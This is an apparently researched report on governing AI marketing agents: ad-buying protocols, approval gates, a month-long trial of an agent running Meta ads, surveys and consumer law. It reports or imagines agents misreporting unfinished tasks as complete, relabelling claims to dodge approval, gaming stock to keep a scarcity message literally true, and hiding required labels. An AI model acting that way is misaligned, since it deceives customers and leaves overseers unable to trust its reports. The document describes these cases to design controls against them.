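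AdCP 3.0 marks campaign governance as experimental, so it can change between releases with six weeks' notice, and only sellers that declare support take part. The release notes for version 3.1 don't announce a change in that status, though the developers' guide lists the spending-authority component of campaign governance as "stable". An advertiser should ask each seller whether it has declared support, because with those that haven't, the advertiser has only the checks on its own side and any caps it has set.

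Developers can run the protocol's standard tests against their own governance agent. According to the guide, if they forget to install a testing tool, every important step is skipped and the agent passes without doing anything. The official grader counts such a pass as a failure. Anyone testing an approval gate should likewise confirm that the gate received the forbidden request.

### AAMP and the draft OpenProposal

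IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, has a rival set of protocols. According to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab names its agentic ad initiative AAMP*, it named them the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) on February 26, 2026, partly because people kept mistaking two components for the whole programme.

TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising* lists the new features of version 2.3, which includes a buyer agent and a seller agent. Any path that commits spending is now deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result, and purchases outside certain value thresholds need a person's approval. Every path that can change a price also has a check on the server, which a language model can't skip even if it makes an error.

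A threshold based on value is easy to enforce because software only has to compare two numbers, but it is also easy to get around by accident. If the threshold is $5,000, an agent can make four purchases of $4,900 and commit $19,600 without approval, so the company also needs a limit on the running total. No threshold based on value would stop the knee claim.

The same version has an approval gate for vendors, the companies an agent might buy from. When the gate is on, the system removes unapproved vendors before the agent processes them and checks again just before it completes a transaction. The second check would catch a vendor that had since lost its approval. But PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* reports that the gate is off by default and stays invisible until the company supplies a verification key. A company could therefore truthfully say that it uses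 AAMP 2.3 without checking any vendors.

In September 2026, IAB Tech Lab announced AAMP 3.0, built around the OpenProposal specification. Sellers can use OpenProposal to describe their advertising products and answer buyers' briefs in a form that agents can read. It was still a draft for public comment when Brinsa wrote about it on November 20. OpenProposal standardizes the format of offers but doesn't limit which ones an agent may accept. It could help indirectly with human approval, because offers with the same fields are easier to compare.

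Brinsa also cites Alexandra Balashoiu of Onetag, an advertising exchange, who writes that AAMP adds approval gates and price verification for certain commercial actions. Onetag is working with IAB Tech Lab to adopt AAMP, so her description reflects plans more than actual use.

Both sets of protocols run one check early and another just before money is spent. They differ in how much they specify about the advertiser's intentions. AdCP's checks refer back to a single plan with a total budget, a split between channels and a list of policies. AAMP 2.3's controls address particular risks, such as an invented price, a large purchase or an unapproved vendor.

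### Amazon's tiers at the gateway

AdCP and AAMP cover ad buying, but a marketing agent may also send emails, change prices and edit the shop's website. AWS's three tiers (autonomous, notify and approve) apply to agents of any kind. AWS recommends writing the tiers as rules in Cedar, a permissions language, and having a gateway check each request against them before it reaches the tool that would carry it out.

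At the shoe shop, an agent could choose among approved headlines on its own. It could also move up to $100 a day between advertisements, with a notice to the owner, but would need approval for a new product claim. The gateway should work out the tier from the request itself. If it relies on the agent's description, an agent could avoid approval by calling the knee claim a "minor wording change".

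This method works better for numbers than for words. A simple rule can check that $150 is more than $100, but not whether "kind to your knees" is a medical claim. The shop could send all new text to the claim-checking program from the previous section and have the gateway act on the result.

AWS also recommends an automatic filter that rejects clear violations, so that people review only the ambiguous cases. This saves reviewers' time, but they may not be able to resolve those cases either. For example, if neither the manager nor the agent can tell which of two harmless headlines will sell more shoes, asking the manager does not improve the choice.

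When an action needs human review, AWS recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the agent's past actions. It also advises companies to monitor the number of waiting requests. If the agent makes 60 requests a day and the manager can properly review 40, 100 will be waiting by the end of a five-day week. The manager may then start approving faster, so a growing queue is a reason to require approval for fewer kinds of change or to add a reviewer.

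### Settings on Google, Meta and Amazon

Most small companies will never write a Cedar rule or run a governance agent, so they depend on the settings in their advertising accounts. Two of the most important settings on Google are in Performance Max, a type of campaign in which Google's software decides where advertisements appear. Text customisation lets Google's AI write advertisement text, and final URL expansion lets it choose which page of the advertiser's site a visitor lands on. Google's *Intra-campaign experiments* describes a test that turns these features on for part of a campaign's traffic and leaves them off for the rest.

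This is a good way to find out whether the features increase sales, but it doesn't show whether the new text is true. The shoe shop should treat text customisation as permission to publish headlines that nobody there has read. Final URL expansion could send customers to an old blog post that recommends the shoe for bad knees, so the owner should check which pages it could use before switching it on.

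Two Google tools in the same account can follow different approval rules. Ads Advisor waits for approval each time, while automatic recommendations that an advertiser has allowed take effect without further approval. An owner used to approving Ads Advisor's suggestions could easily assume that nothing else in the account changes without approval. PPC Land's *Advertising platforms merge behind AI agents as infrastructure scramble intensifies* reports that Google planned to bring Ads Advisor to all English-language accounts in early December 2025.

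An outside agent can make some changes on Meta that are hard to undo. AdCrunch warns that archiving a campaign is nearly irreversible, because an archived item can't go back to running. The shop should therefore let its agent pause campaigns but leave archiving to a person. On Amazon Ads, the advertiser still has to work out which decisions count as critical.

Platforms add features and change defaults, so every few months the owner should list all the automatic features in the settings and note which are on. Comparing the shop's decision log each day with the account change histories that Google and Meta keep would catch changes in between. A change that appears in the platform's history but not in the shop's log came from the platform's automation, a colleague, or an agent that didn't record it. The software that makes this comparison should be separate from the agent.

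### Who gains when the agent spends more

Advertising platforms earn more when advertisers spend more, so their interests can conflict with the advertiser's even when every figure they show is correct. Suppose the shop makes $40 on each pair of shoes before advertising costs, and $600 a day of advertising sells 25 pairs. Its daily profit after advertising is 25 × $40 − $600 = $400. The platform's agent recommends raising the budget to $700, and sales go up to 27 pairs. The profit is now 27 × $40 − $700 = $380, so the platform gains $100 a day in revenue and the shop loses $20 a day in profit.

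The two extra sales cost $50 each, more than the $40 that the shop makes on each pair, but the loss is hard to spot because the average cost of a sale has risen only from $24 to about $26. An agent with a target of $30 a sale would have approved the increase too, even if the shop had built that agent itself.

This can happen even when the platform acts in good faith. The platform has some interest in its customers' profits, because advertisers who lose money eventually leave, but that protects the shop only if the owner can see the loss. The shop should keep control of its total budget, have a person approve any increase, and ask what the additional sales would cost instead of what the average sale costs.

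Systems also differ in who runs the checks. PubMatic, which sells advertising space for publishers, has introduced a system in which an advertiser's administrator sets rules and approval thresholds. PubMatic's platform checks every transaction against them, whichever agent started it, according to Martechvibe's *PubMatic Unveils Governance Architecture for Autonomous Advertising*. A faulty buying agent can't skip such a check. But the system covers only purchases made through PubMatic, which has a financial interest in their going ahead. In AdCP, the seller must ask the advertiser's governance agent, which decides. That is a better division of roles when the two sides' interests differ.

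Administrators write PubMatic's rules in ordinary language, so the rules can be ambiguous, just as instructions to an agent can. "Keep weekly spending around $4,000" could be stored as a limit of $4,000 or $4,400. The administrator should read the exact stored limit, then test it by trying to place an order for one dollar more.

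## Case reports and surveys: what happened when agents ran campaigns

In January 2026, the owner of a small AI consulting business gave an agent $1,500 and full control of a Meta advertising account for a month. The agent ran on Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can read and write files, run commands and hand tasks to other AI agents. Its job was to find qualified subscribers for a newsletter about AI and marketing, ideally for less than $2.50 each. The owner describes the trial in Technically's *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* (2026).

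The agent made the images, published the advertisements, created versions of the sign-up page and decided how to spend the budget, with no approval step. The owner spent about two minutes each morning typing one command, and estimates that a human media buyer would have spent one to two hours a day on the same campaign.

### Thirty-one days of decisions

Each session began with no memory of the day before, so a second process first read all the earlier logs and summarised them. The agent then fetched Meta's figures for the whole trial, the past week, the previous day and the current day. It made its decisions, carried them out and wrote up the log. On some days it chose to change nothing. By the end, the logs ran to more than 5,500 lines.

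In the first week, the agent tried whiteboard sketches, magazine covers, cardboard signs and other formats, but Meta's software did not show most of them. The agent paused two formats when their cost per lead reached $8, the trial's maximum. The ads that looked handwritten did best. On day 12, a whiteboard sketch offering a free pack of AI skills brought in leads at $1.29 each, and the agent, following its preset rules, raised the daily budget by 20%, from $50 to $60.

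The log entry for that decision recorded the hypothesis that the whiteboard ad could keep its cost per lead below $2. It listed confidence as medium to high, because costs had been under target for three days but the sample was small. The revisit trigger was a seven-day cost per lead above $3, which would return the budget to $50.

This rule is sensible when a mistake costs little. If the cost per lead had jumped from $1.90 to $6 the next morning, the seven-day average would have passed $3 on the fourth day. By then, the increase would have added only $40 of spending.

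The rule did not cover who the subscribers were. On day 16, a check found that many sign-ups came from cleaning companies, recruitment agencies and others who would never pay for a product aimed at marketers. By then, about half the budget had been spent, although the agent had been able to look at this data since the first day.

The article is inconsistent about who started that check. According to one passage, the agent didn't look until day 16. According to another, it had no concept of lead quality until the owner "forced the issue". If the agent started the check, the loop found a flaw in its own proxy metric, though late. If the owner did, the trial was less hands-off than the article claims, and the agent might have gone on buying useless leads until the money ran out.

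The agent responded with five advertisements in language that only a specialist would recognise, but Meta's software didn't show four of them to anybody. The agent also wrote itself a rule called the "Local Pizza Shop Test", under which an ad was too general and needed rewriting if a pizza shop owner would understand it and want to click on it. Once the rule was in the log, it could influence every later advertisement, so a person with little time would do better to review rules like this one than to read another headline.

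On day 20, the reported cost per lead fell to $2.26, an apparent breakthrough that occurred because Meta had credited leads to the wrong day or advertisement. The agent then made a rule to use seven-day averages instead of single days. At the trial's average cost, $50 a day buys about eight leads, but chance alone can produce three on one day and fourteen on another, so the cost per lead can vary from about $3.60 to $17. Over seven days, the same daily budget buys about 57 leads, and the range narrows to roughly $4.90 to $8.30. The rule would also have delayed the budget increase on day 12, which was based on three days of results.

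The trial ended with 243 leads for $1,493, or $6.14 each. At the target cost, the same money would have bought 597. The spending limits kept the account within its $1,500 budget but couldn't ensure that the leads were worth having.

The owner also thinks the agent was cautious because its instructions included the trial's end date. In the owner's view, a good strategist would have experimented boldly for two weeks and then refined the winners. The end date may explain the caution, but nobody ran a second agent without it for comparison.

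### The owner's one manual change

After 21 days, the owner changed the sign-up form to accept only work email addresses, and the cost per lead rose above $50. The owner reversed the change a few days later, but the account never fully recovered. Technically presents this as the trial's biggest drop in performance and notes the irony that a person caused it.

But the change can't explain why the trial missed its target. If spending was even, the first 21 days cost about $1,010. Even if all 243 leads had arrived in those days, each would have cost about $4.16, well above the $2.50 target. The agent's excited reaction to $2.26 per lead on day 20 also suggests that leads had cost more than that for some time.

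It isn't clear that the change made the leads worse value, either, because it altered what counted as a lead. Suppose the new form let in only the kind of marketer the owner wanted, at $50 a lead. If one in eight of the earlier subscribers was that kind of marketer, each useful lead had already cost about $49 at $6.14 a subscriber, so the change made little difference. If half of them were, each useful lead had cost about $12, and the change roughly quadrupled the cost. The article doesn't report the share, so we can't tell which is closer to what happened.

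The failure to recover has several possible causes too. Meta's software targets people who resemble those who have already signed up, and at $50 a lead it had only about one new example a day to learn from. The newsletter's Australian audience was also small, and after three weeks many likely subscribers may have already seen the advertisements. The agent had started trying to attract better leads only days before. Nobody can separate these effects, because there was only one account and several changes happened close together.

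A split test could have compared the two forms directly. The agent could already make versions of the sign-up page, so the owner could have shown the new form to a random half of visitors. If a lead really cost $6 through the old form and $50 through the new one, spending $50 a day for a week would have brought in about 28 leads through the old form and three or four through the new one. The owner could then have looked at who those leads were.

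The agent's budget increase came with a written condition for undoing it. The article mentions no such condition for the owner's decision to restrict who could subscribe, which stayed in place for days at more than six times the $8 maximum. That decision was strategic and the owner's to make, but it belonged in the decision log with a hypothesis and a condition for revisiting it, like any other change.

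### What Anthropic's marketers review

Anthropic, which makes such agents, uses them more cautiously in its own advertising. Austin Lau, one of its growth marketers, built two tools with Claude Code although he had never written code before (Anthropic, 2026).

One tool writes text for Google search advertisements, which need 15 headlines each. Lau supplies existing text, keywords and data from past campaigns. Claude, Anthropic's language model, checks these against stored instructions on the brand's tone, the accuracy of product claims and Google's recommended practice, then drafts headlines and descriptions. It also starts from examples that Anthropic's product marketers and copywriters helped write. Lau refines the drafts through repeated exchanges with Claude. The results go into a file, which a person reviews before uploading it to Google.

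Lau brings past results to each session himself, whereas the newsletter agent read its own logs. Lau's method is slower, but it gives him a chance to catch a false lesson each time. Human review can still miss misleading combinations, because Google combines the headlines itself. Fifteen headlines make 105 possible pairs, and two headlines that are each accurate could mislead when they appear together.

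The other tool works in Figma, a design program. Lau pastes in a list of headlines, and the tool places each one on copies of an image in different sizes. It writes nothing new, so reviewers mostly need to check the layout.

Anthropic reports that the time to make an advertisement fell from 30 minutes to 30 seconds. In the same article, it reports that the Figma tool saves almost 30 minutes on each large batch of images, which is a much smaller saving per advertisement. Thirty seconds is too short to read 15 headlines and 4 descriptions carefully, so the figure presumably excludes review. The article gives no results for sales or sign-ups, and Anthropic sells the product it describes. The article does show that the company's own marketer could draft advertisements faster and kept the final check.

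### Checkpoints for engineers at Meta

Meta has given an agent a longer job, with people involved at set points. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves the models Meta uses to predict how people will respond to ads, rather than running campaigns itself. It proposes a change to a model, plans experiments, edits the code, trains the new version and writes a report on the results.

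| When an engineer steps in | What the engineer decides |
|---|---|
| After the agent proposes ideas | Whether to accept an idea or substitute another |
| After it plans the experiments | Which experiments to run and how much computing to spend |
| After it runs them | Whether the results and statistics are sound |
| After it writes a proposal | What to revise before the normal review |

An engineer can also stop the work at any of these points. Gao and colleagues argue that the checkpoints limit the damage from any one decision, and give the example of catching invented code before training begins. But the agent edits the code and starts training in the same stage, between the second and third checkpoints, so an engineer may not see the code before training. According to their list of failures, automatic tests, not people, caught calls to functions that didn't exist.

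In another common failure, the agent promoted a change based on a single training run. Software made this much rarer by repeating the run when results varied too much. Some weaker language models invented job identifiers and reported unfinished tasks as complete. A program can check for all these errors, which leaves engineers free to judge ideas and trade-offs.

In one test, the system reduced a model's prediction error by 2.56%, compared with 0.44% for an earlier version that tried a single idea. Both figures come from stored data, not live advertising. Some gains disappeared when colleagues updated the model that the agent was trying to beat. Gao and colleagues report, without giving figures, that reviewers accepted the agent's proposals much more often than those from the earlier, manual process, partly because the statistics and documentation were better. Good documentation helps reviewers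 check a proposal, but it may also make them more willing to approve it without checking.

The agent stores what it learns about each technique for use on other models, and engineers can review these entries as they would review a code change. The shoe shop could easily adopt a similar review. Its manager would approve an idea and a test budget, let the agent run the test, then read the conclusion before the agent saved it to memory. By reading the conclusion first, the manager would have caught a lesson such as "customers prefer green wording" before the agent applied it to every email.

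### Whether approval is a person's main job

Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media, who wants a person in every task, described a possible setup in which one agent builds a campaign, a second handles governance, and a person who understands the campaign's objectives gives final approval. Brinsa points out that two agents can agree because both have misread the objective, so the human approval is the part worth keeping.

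Jamie Domenici, chief marketing officer of marketing software company Klaviyo, takes nearly the opposite view in AdNews' *Why human-in-the-loop is the wrong way to think about AI marketing* (2026). Domenici argues that final approval made sense when AI drafted subject lines, but not when it can choose a campaign's audience, text, timing and channels from a single instruction, and that a person whose only job is to approve things is already redundant. Domenici compares the marketer to an orchestra conductor, with the job of setting the strategy, protecting the brand and recognising when something works technically but feels wrong.

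Domenici is right about the volume. If a company sends a million different messages, reading them at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours. But Domenici doesn't explain in the column what would stop a false claim before customers saw it, since a person supervising the campaign as it runs would notice the claim only after it had gone out.

Klaviyo seems less sure than its marketing chief. According to Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, Klaviyo's definition of an AI agent includes human sign-off, while Amazon's guide leaves it out.

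The two positions differ less than they seem to if people approve a list of message parts, as with Aampe's agents, rather than every message. Someone still has to give final approval when the combined result is riskier than its parts, as with a large media purchase. Each speaker recommends the arrangement that suits their own business. Harden's agency spends clients' money on such purchases, while Klaviyo's customers send large numbers of cheap messages.

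Others at WPP, the group that owns WPP Media, also reserve decisions for people. Index Exchange (2026) summarises the view of Lauren Wetzel, who runs data and technology at WPP, as agents taking part while humans make the final decision. When WPP launched a buying agent for video in June 2026, it also announced a coalition of media owners and standards bodies. Digiday's *'Humans at the helm, agents in the loop'* interpreted the coalition as an attempt to reassure nervous marketers. According to AdExchanger's *Autonomous Ad Buying Just Ain't Ready Yet*, Emily Lai of WPP Media told an industry event that 80% to 90% of campaigns are too complex for AI to handle alone. She said simple purchases with little targeting might be an exception. Agencies have an incentive to consider campaigns complex because they charge for their people's expertise. Software companies similarly have an incentive to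 consider human approval outdated.

Some of those who want human approval expect to need less of it over time. At the launch of AdCP, the standard for buying agents, Anne Coghlan of the advertising technology company Scope3 described human approval of large campaigns and advertisements as the rule "right now", according to AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand*. Harden's position has no such time limit. A company that agrees with Coghlan therefore has a reason to collect evidence for removing an approval requirement, which would be pointless if it agreed with Harden.

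### A 40% improvement without a baseline

Index Exchange, which sells advertising space for publishers, hosted a panel that included Harden and published a recap on November 13, 2026. Brinsa examined the recap's most striking result. Jen Scheel of the agency group dentsu had tested a buying platform's agent on live campaigns, including their setup. According to the recap, the test improved the cost per booking by about 40%. The recap then quotes Scheel as saying the team could work 40% faster.

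If the cost per booking falls from $50 to $30, the same advertising money brings in two-thirds more bookings. Working 40% faster cuts the time each task takes by about 29%, but doesn't necessarily bring in any bookings. The recap doesn't explain how the two figures relate, so one may be a garbled version of the other.

Even if both are correct, the 40% is hard to interpret because the recap doesn't name the platform or the client, or give the number of campaigns, the market, the dates or the comparison. A change from six bookings to ten on the same budget could easily be chance, but a change from 600 to 1,000 would be hard to put down to luck. If the client was a hotel and the comparison was with the month before, the start of the holidays could explain the whole change. Brinsa also notes that dentsu is a business partner of Index Exchange.

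Another speaker, Tyler DeNicola of DIRECTV Advertising, said the field was too new for clear results. Brinsa calls this the most useful remark in the recap and advises buyers to decide before a test whether they want to save time or improve results. A test of time saved should include the hours people spend checking and correcting the agent, and a test of results needs a baseline measured beforehand.

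### Where the 6% figure comes from

Surveys cover far more companies than a panel does, but their results can change when others cite them. StackAdapt's *The AI Delegation Gap report* found that 6% of marketers act on advertising platforms' AI recommendations "almost always", according to PPC Land's *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds* (2026). A picture caption in Rijo's explainer on AI marketing gives 6% as the share of marketers who act on AI's advice, omitting "almost always".

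Many more respondents act on the recommendations often than almost always. In North America, 6% do so almost always and another 41% often, for a combined 47%. The combined share is 59% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 60% in Asia-Pacific. The average across the three regions, weighted by number of respondents, is about 52%. Roughly half of these marketers therefore follow the advice regularly, whereas according to the caption nearly all of them ignore it.

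The 6% figure may not be too low either, because people who accept almost every recommendation may not be reading them, and some recommendations should be rejected. When respondents gave their reasons for ignoring advice, 42% called it generic or irrelevant, and 12% thought it was timed to increase their spending.

StackAdapt, which sells an AI advertising platform, paid the research firm NewtonX to survey 500 professionals at medium-sized and large organisations in May and June 2026. It separately surveyed 187 of its own clients. StackAdapt advertises the two surveys together as research with 687 marketers and agencies, but the figures here come from the 500. Three hundred of them work in North America, the European respondents are mostly British, and the Asia-Pacific respondents are mostly Australian. The survey did not cover small businesses like the shoe shop.

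### How much authority marketers say they would give

The survey asked whether people were comfortable with four levels of AI authority. Ninety percent were comfortable with AI that recommends actions, 89% with AI that prepares actions for approval, 78% with AI that acts within rules set by people, and 50% with AI that acts alone after proving its performance. Answers also depended on the respondent's job.

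| Respondents | Comfortable with AI acting within set rules | Comfortable with AI acting alone once proven |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 50% |
| People who set strategy | About 78% | About 58% |
| People who set strategy and run campaigns | About 81% | About 47% |
| People who only run campaigns | About 59% | About 34% |

PPC Land suggests that people who run campaigns are more cautious because they are the first to face the consequences of a bad budget change. They may also have seen more of the software's mistakes, or worry more about their jobs. Whatever the reason, a company that asks only its managers how much authority to give an agent will probably be told to give more than the people running the campaigns would recommend.

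PPC Land also infers from the drop to 50% that marketers worry more about responsibility than accuracy, since the question assumed proven performance. One question is weak evidence for this, because respondents had to decide for themselves what "proven" meant and what the agent would control. A respondent might trust an agent to set bids alone after a year of good results but never to make a medical claim, and would still have had to give one answer for both.

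Companies' use of AI follows a similar pattern. In the same survey, 77% used it for reporting, 69% for creative work and 40% for budgets and bids. Mediaocean, another advertising software company, found 43% of marketers using AI for data analysis but only 19% for coordinating campaigns. *D+ Research*, a survey by the trade publication Digiday, found that 73% of those who used AI in advertising on retailers' sites used it to analyse results. All three surveys, which had different sponsors, found AI more common in analysis than in decisions about money. At least one vendor, Fluency, enforces this difference by blocking agents from changing live budgets on the roughly $3 billion of advertising it manages, according to PPC Land.

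People's stated limits on AI don't always match their account settings. Only 22% of StackAdapt's respondents said they had deliberately chosen most of their platforms' automatic features. The other 78% had at least some running by default that nobody had reviewed. Half of the respondents didn't accept AI acting alone, so at least 28% of the whole sample must have held that view while unreviewed automation ran in their accounts. Some of those features may be trivial, but respondents would have to review them to know.

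### Hours saved and text published

Surveys agree less about whether AI saves time. In StackAdapt's survey, 62% of respondents mentioned reduced manual work, the most common benefit, while 27% mentioned a better return on advertising spending. DoubleVerify, an advertising measurement company, surveyed 2,020 marketers in 25 countries. Rijo (2026) reports in *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* that the use of outside AI bidding tools rose from 42% to 50% in a year, but manual optimisation fell by only 14 minutes a week, to just under ten hours.

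An average can hide a large saving for a few people. If the whole fall in the average came from the extra 8% of marketers who took up AI bidding, each of them saved almost three hours a week. Marketers could equally be spending the saved time checking the software. Finding out would require following the same people before and after they adopted a tool, which neither survey did.

Ahrefs, which sells software for improving websites' search rankings, surveyed about 300 marketers, and only 3% trusted AI text without human review. Yet 7% of those who used AI published its text mostly unedited (Rijo, *Ahrefs finds 7% of AI-using marketers publish mostly unedited AI content*, 2026). Some of them may have read the drafts closely and found nothing to change. The gap between the two percentages could also be due to chance, because they represent only about nine people and at most 21.

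None of the surveys counted mistakes. StackAdapt asked its survey respondents who would be accountable for a bad AI decision and let them choose more than one answer. The team as a whole and the leader who approved the recommendation each got 31%, the campaign manager 28%, and the person operating the account 26%, while 17% said nobody was clearly accountable.

The newsletter trial had a clear owner but no independent evaluation, because the same agent bought the leads, assessed them and wrote the record. "An agent shouldn't evaluate its own work," a company spokesperson said in Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. In the same article, the head of the media consultancy Ebiquity asked who is legally responsible when a buying or selling agent makes a mistake: the maker of the model, the company that licenses or maintains the agent, or the exchange where the agents trade. A company can't settle that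 legal question alone, but it can name one person in the decision log for each type of change before the agent starts making it.

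## Legal duties that bear on which changes agents may make

When a marketing agent misleads a customer, the company using it is responsible, even if another company built the agent. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does. In the US, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2024 that existing law has no exemption for AI.

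Few marketing laws require a person to approve a change. Most forbid a result or require a label or a record, and software can help companies comply with these rules. The table lists the main rules in force in December 2026.

| What the agent does | What the law requires | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a product claim or an offer (US, EU, UK) | It must not mislead, and the company needs evidence for factual claims | No, though the CMA expects regular human review |
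| Manipulates people in a way likely to cause significant harm (EU) | Nobody may do it | No, and approval doesn't make it lawful |
| Shows an invented person in an advertisement (New York) | A label | No |
| Sets a price using a customer's personal data (New York) | A label | No |
| Uses personal data to choose who gets a message (EU) | A legal basis, and an end to marketing when the customer objects | Usually not |
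| Makes a decision with serious effects on one person (EU) | Narrow grounds and safeguards | A person must at least be available to review it, in most cases |

### Product claims

The American FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if nobody meant to deceive them. An advertiser also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it, and the FTC expects scientific evidence for health claims. If the shoe shop published "prevents knee injuries" and only later found a study to support it, the shop would still have broken the rule.

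The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers false statements and accurate ones presented deceptively. Authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company has none. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar rules, and companies that break them risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

A learning loop works in the opposite order, because the agent publishes first and collects evidence afterwards. The evidence is also the wrong kind, since a thousand extra sales would show that customers believed the knee claim, not that the shoe protects knees.

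None of these laws requires a person to approve the wording. The claim-checking program described earlier could hold back unsupported health claims, but somebody still has to judge whether a study of twelve athletes is enough to support a claim. The CMA recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review any AI-generated campaign, especially its public statements. This is guidance on how to comply, and "regularly" needn't mean before every change. A weekly check might be enough for an agent that only chooses among approved headlines.

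### A scarcity message that sells

Suppose the shop's agent tests the line "Only 3 pairs left" on its product pages. It shows the line to 10,000 randomly chosen visitors, who buy 260 pairs. Another 10,000 visitors don't see it and buy 200. At $40 a pair before advertising costs, the 60 extra sales are worth $2,400. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 18 to 102 extra sales.

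The line was true for only 1,000 of the visitors who saw it. For the other 9,000, the shop had plenty of pairs in stock.

The test measured whether the line sells shoes, but the legal question is whether it misleads people. Under the EU and UK rules, a false statement about availability is misleading if it is likely to make an average customer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An authority would normally have to argue that point, but here the shop has run a randomised experiment that proves it and saved the result in its decision log. A larger increase in sales therefore strengthens the case against the shop.

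For some false messages, an authority doesn't need to show any effect on customers. The EU directive lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the customer. The UK has a similar list. A countdown clock that restarts every midnight would be hard to defend under either list.

The test itself is a breach, because 9,000 people have read a false statement by the time it ends. Requiring approval between the test and the full launch would therefore be too late. The shop needs a rule that applies while the agent is still testing.

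Software can enforce such a rule by showing the line only when the stock record supports it. A person would approve the rule once, and the agent could then use the line without further approval. If the line works equally well on visitors for whom it is true, it will bring in about six extra sales per 10,000 visitors, worth $240. That is about a tenth of the measured gain, and the rest depended on showing the line to visitors for whom it was false.

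An agent that also controls the stock shown on the website could get around this by releasing shoes three pairs at a time. The line would then always be literally true, even with 400 pairs in the warehouse. The EU directive's rule on deceptive presentation could still apply, so the software should count the pairs in the warehouse.

### Manipulation

According to the law firm Ashurst, the CMA considers that an agent would probably break the law by steering, pressuring or misleading consumers. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

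The false scarcity line might meet every part of this test except significant harm, which buying a $90 pair of shoes a week too early rarely causes. Ordinary consumer law is therefore the more likely basis for a case. The act's introductory text also states that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

Another part of Article 5 bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. A learning loop could breach this ban without anyone planning it, because the ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those built to do so. For example, a lender's agent might learn from responses alone that people who have just missed a payment are the most likely to accept another expensive loan late at night.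 It would then target people in debt even though no one at the lender chose to. The lender could look for this by checking who receives each offer, since acceptance rates alone wouldn't show it.

### Synthetic pictures and people

Article 50 of the AI Act divides labelling duties between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. Providers must mark AI-generated pictures, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the start dates as August 2, 2026 for new systems and December 2 for systems already on the market, so the duty now applies to both. Material in circulation before August 2 doesn't need to be marked retroactively, although the European Commission recommends it where feasible, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

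A company that uses such a system has to tell people when it publishes a deepfake, which the act defines as generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It also has to disclose when AI wrote text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Breaches of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

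The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer they know is in an advertisement. It defines a synthetic performer as a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. An invented runner therefore needs a label in New York, whereas in the EU a picture of that runner might count as a deepfake only because of something else in it, such as a real race. The New York law exempts audio advertisements and AI used only to translate a human performer's words.

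The New York law took effect on June 9, 2026. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that the duty to disclose depends on whether an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, not on whether it misleads anyone, so evidence that customers don't mind is no defence. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If a court counted every version of an advertisement separately, an agent that published 40 unlabelled versions could cost the shop $196,000.

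The law applies only when the advertiser has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. The text doesn't settle whether a shop has that knowledge when its agent adds a synthetic runner to a picture that nobody at the shop has looked at. But lack of knowledge would be a risky defence for a shop that had switched on image generation and kept a log of every picture.

The agent shouldn't control the label. If labelled pictures get fewer clicks, an agent rewarded for clicks will learn to choose versions where the label is small or missing. Separate software can add a fixed label to every generated picture of a person after the agent has finished.

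### Prices based on personal data

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025. It applies when an algorithm sets a price using data that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device. The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025) gives the exact words that must appear with the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

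The shop's agent needs no label if it cuts a shoe from $90 to $80 for everybody because the warehouse is full, but it probably needs one if it offers $80 to a single customer because that person has looked at the shoe four times. Insurers, many financial firms, and prices below those in a subscriber's existing contract are exempt. Before going to court, the state's attorney general must send the company a letter setting a deadline for fixing the problem. A company that continues the violation after the deadline can face a court order and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

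The state legislature voted in June 2026 to replace this label with a ban. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on the bill, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). She had not signed it by mid-November. If the bill becomes law on December 31, it will take effect at the end of June 2027. It would remove the warning letter and raise the maximum penalty to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

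The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would still allow a shop to base a discount on a customer's past purchases there, as long as the shop disclosed this, didn't combine the purchase history with most other data, and gave the discount to everyone who met the published conditions.

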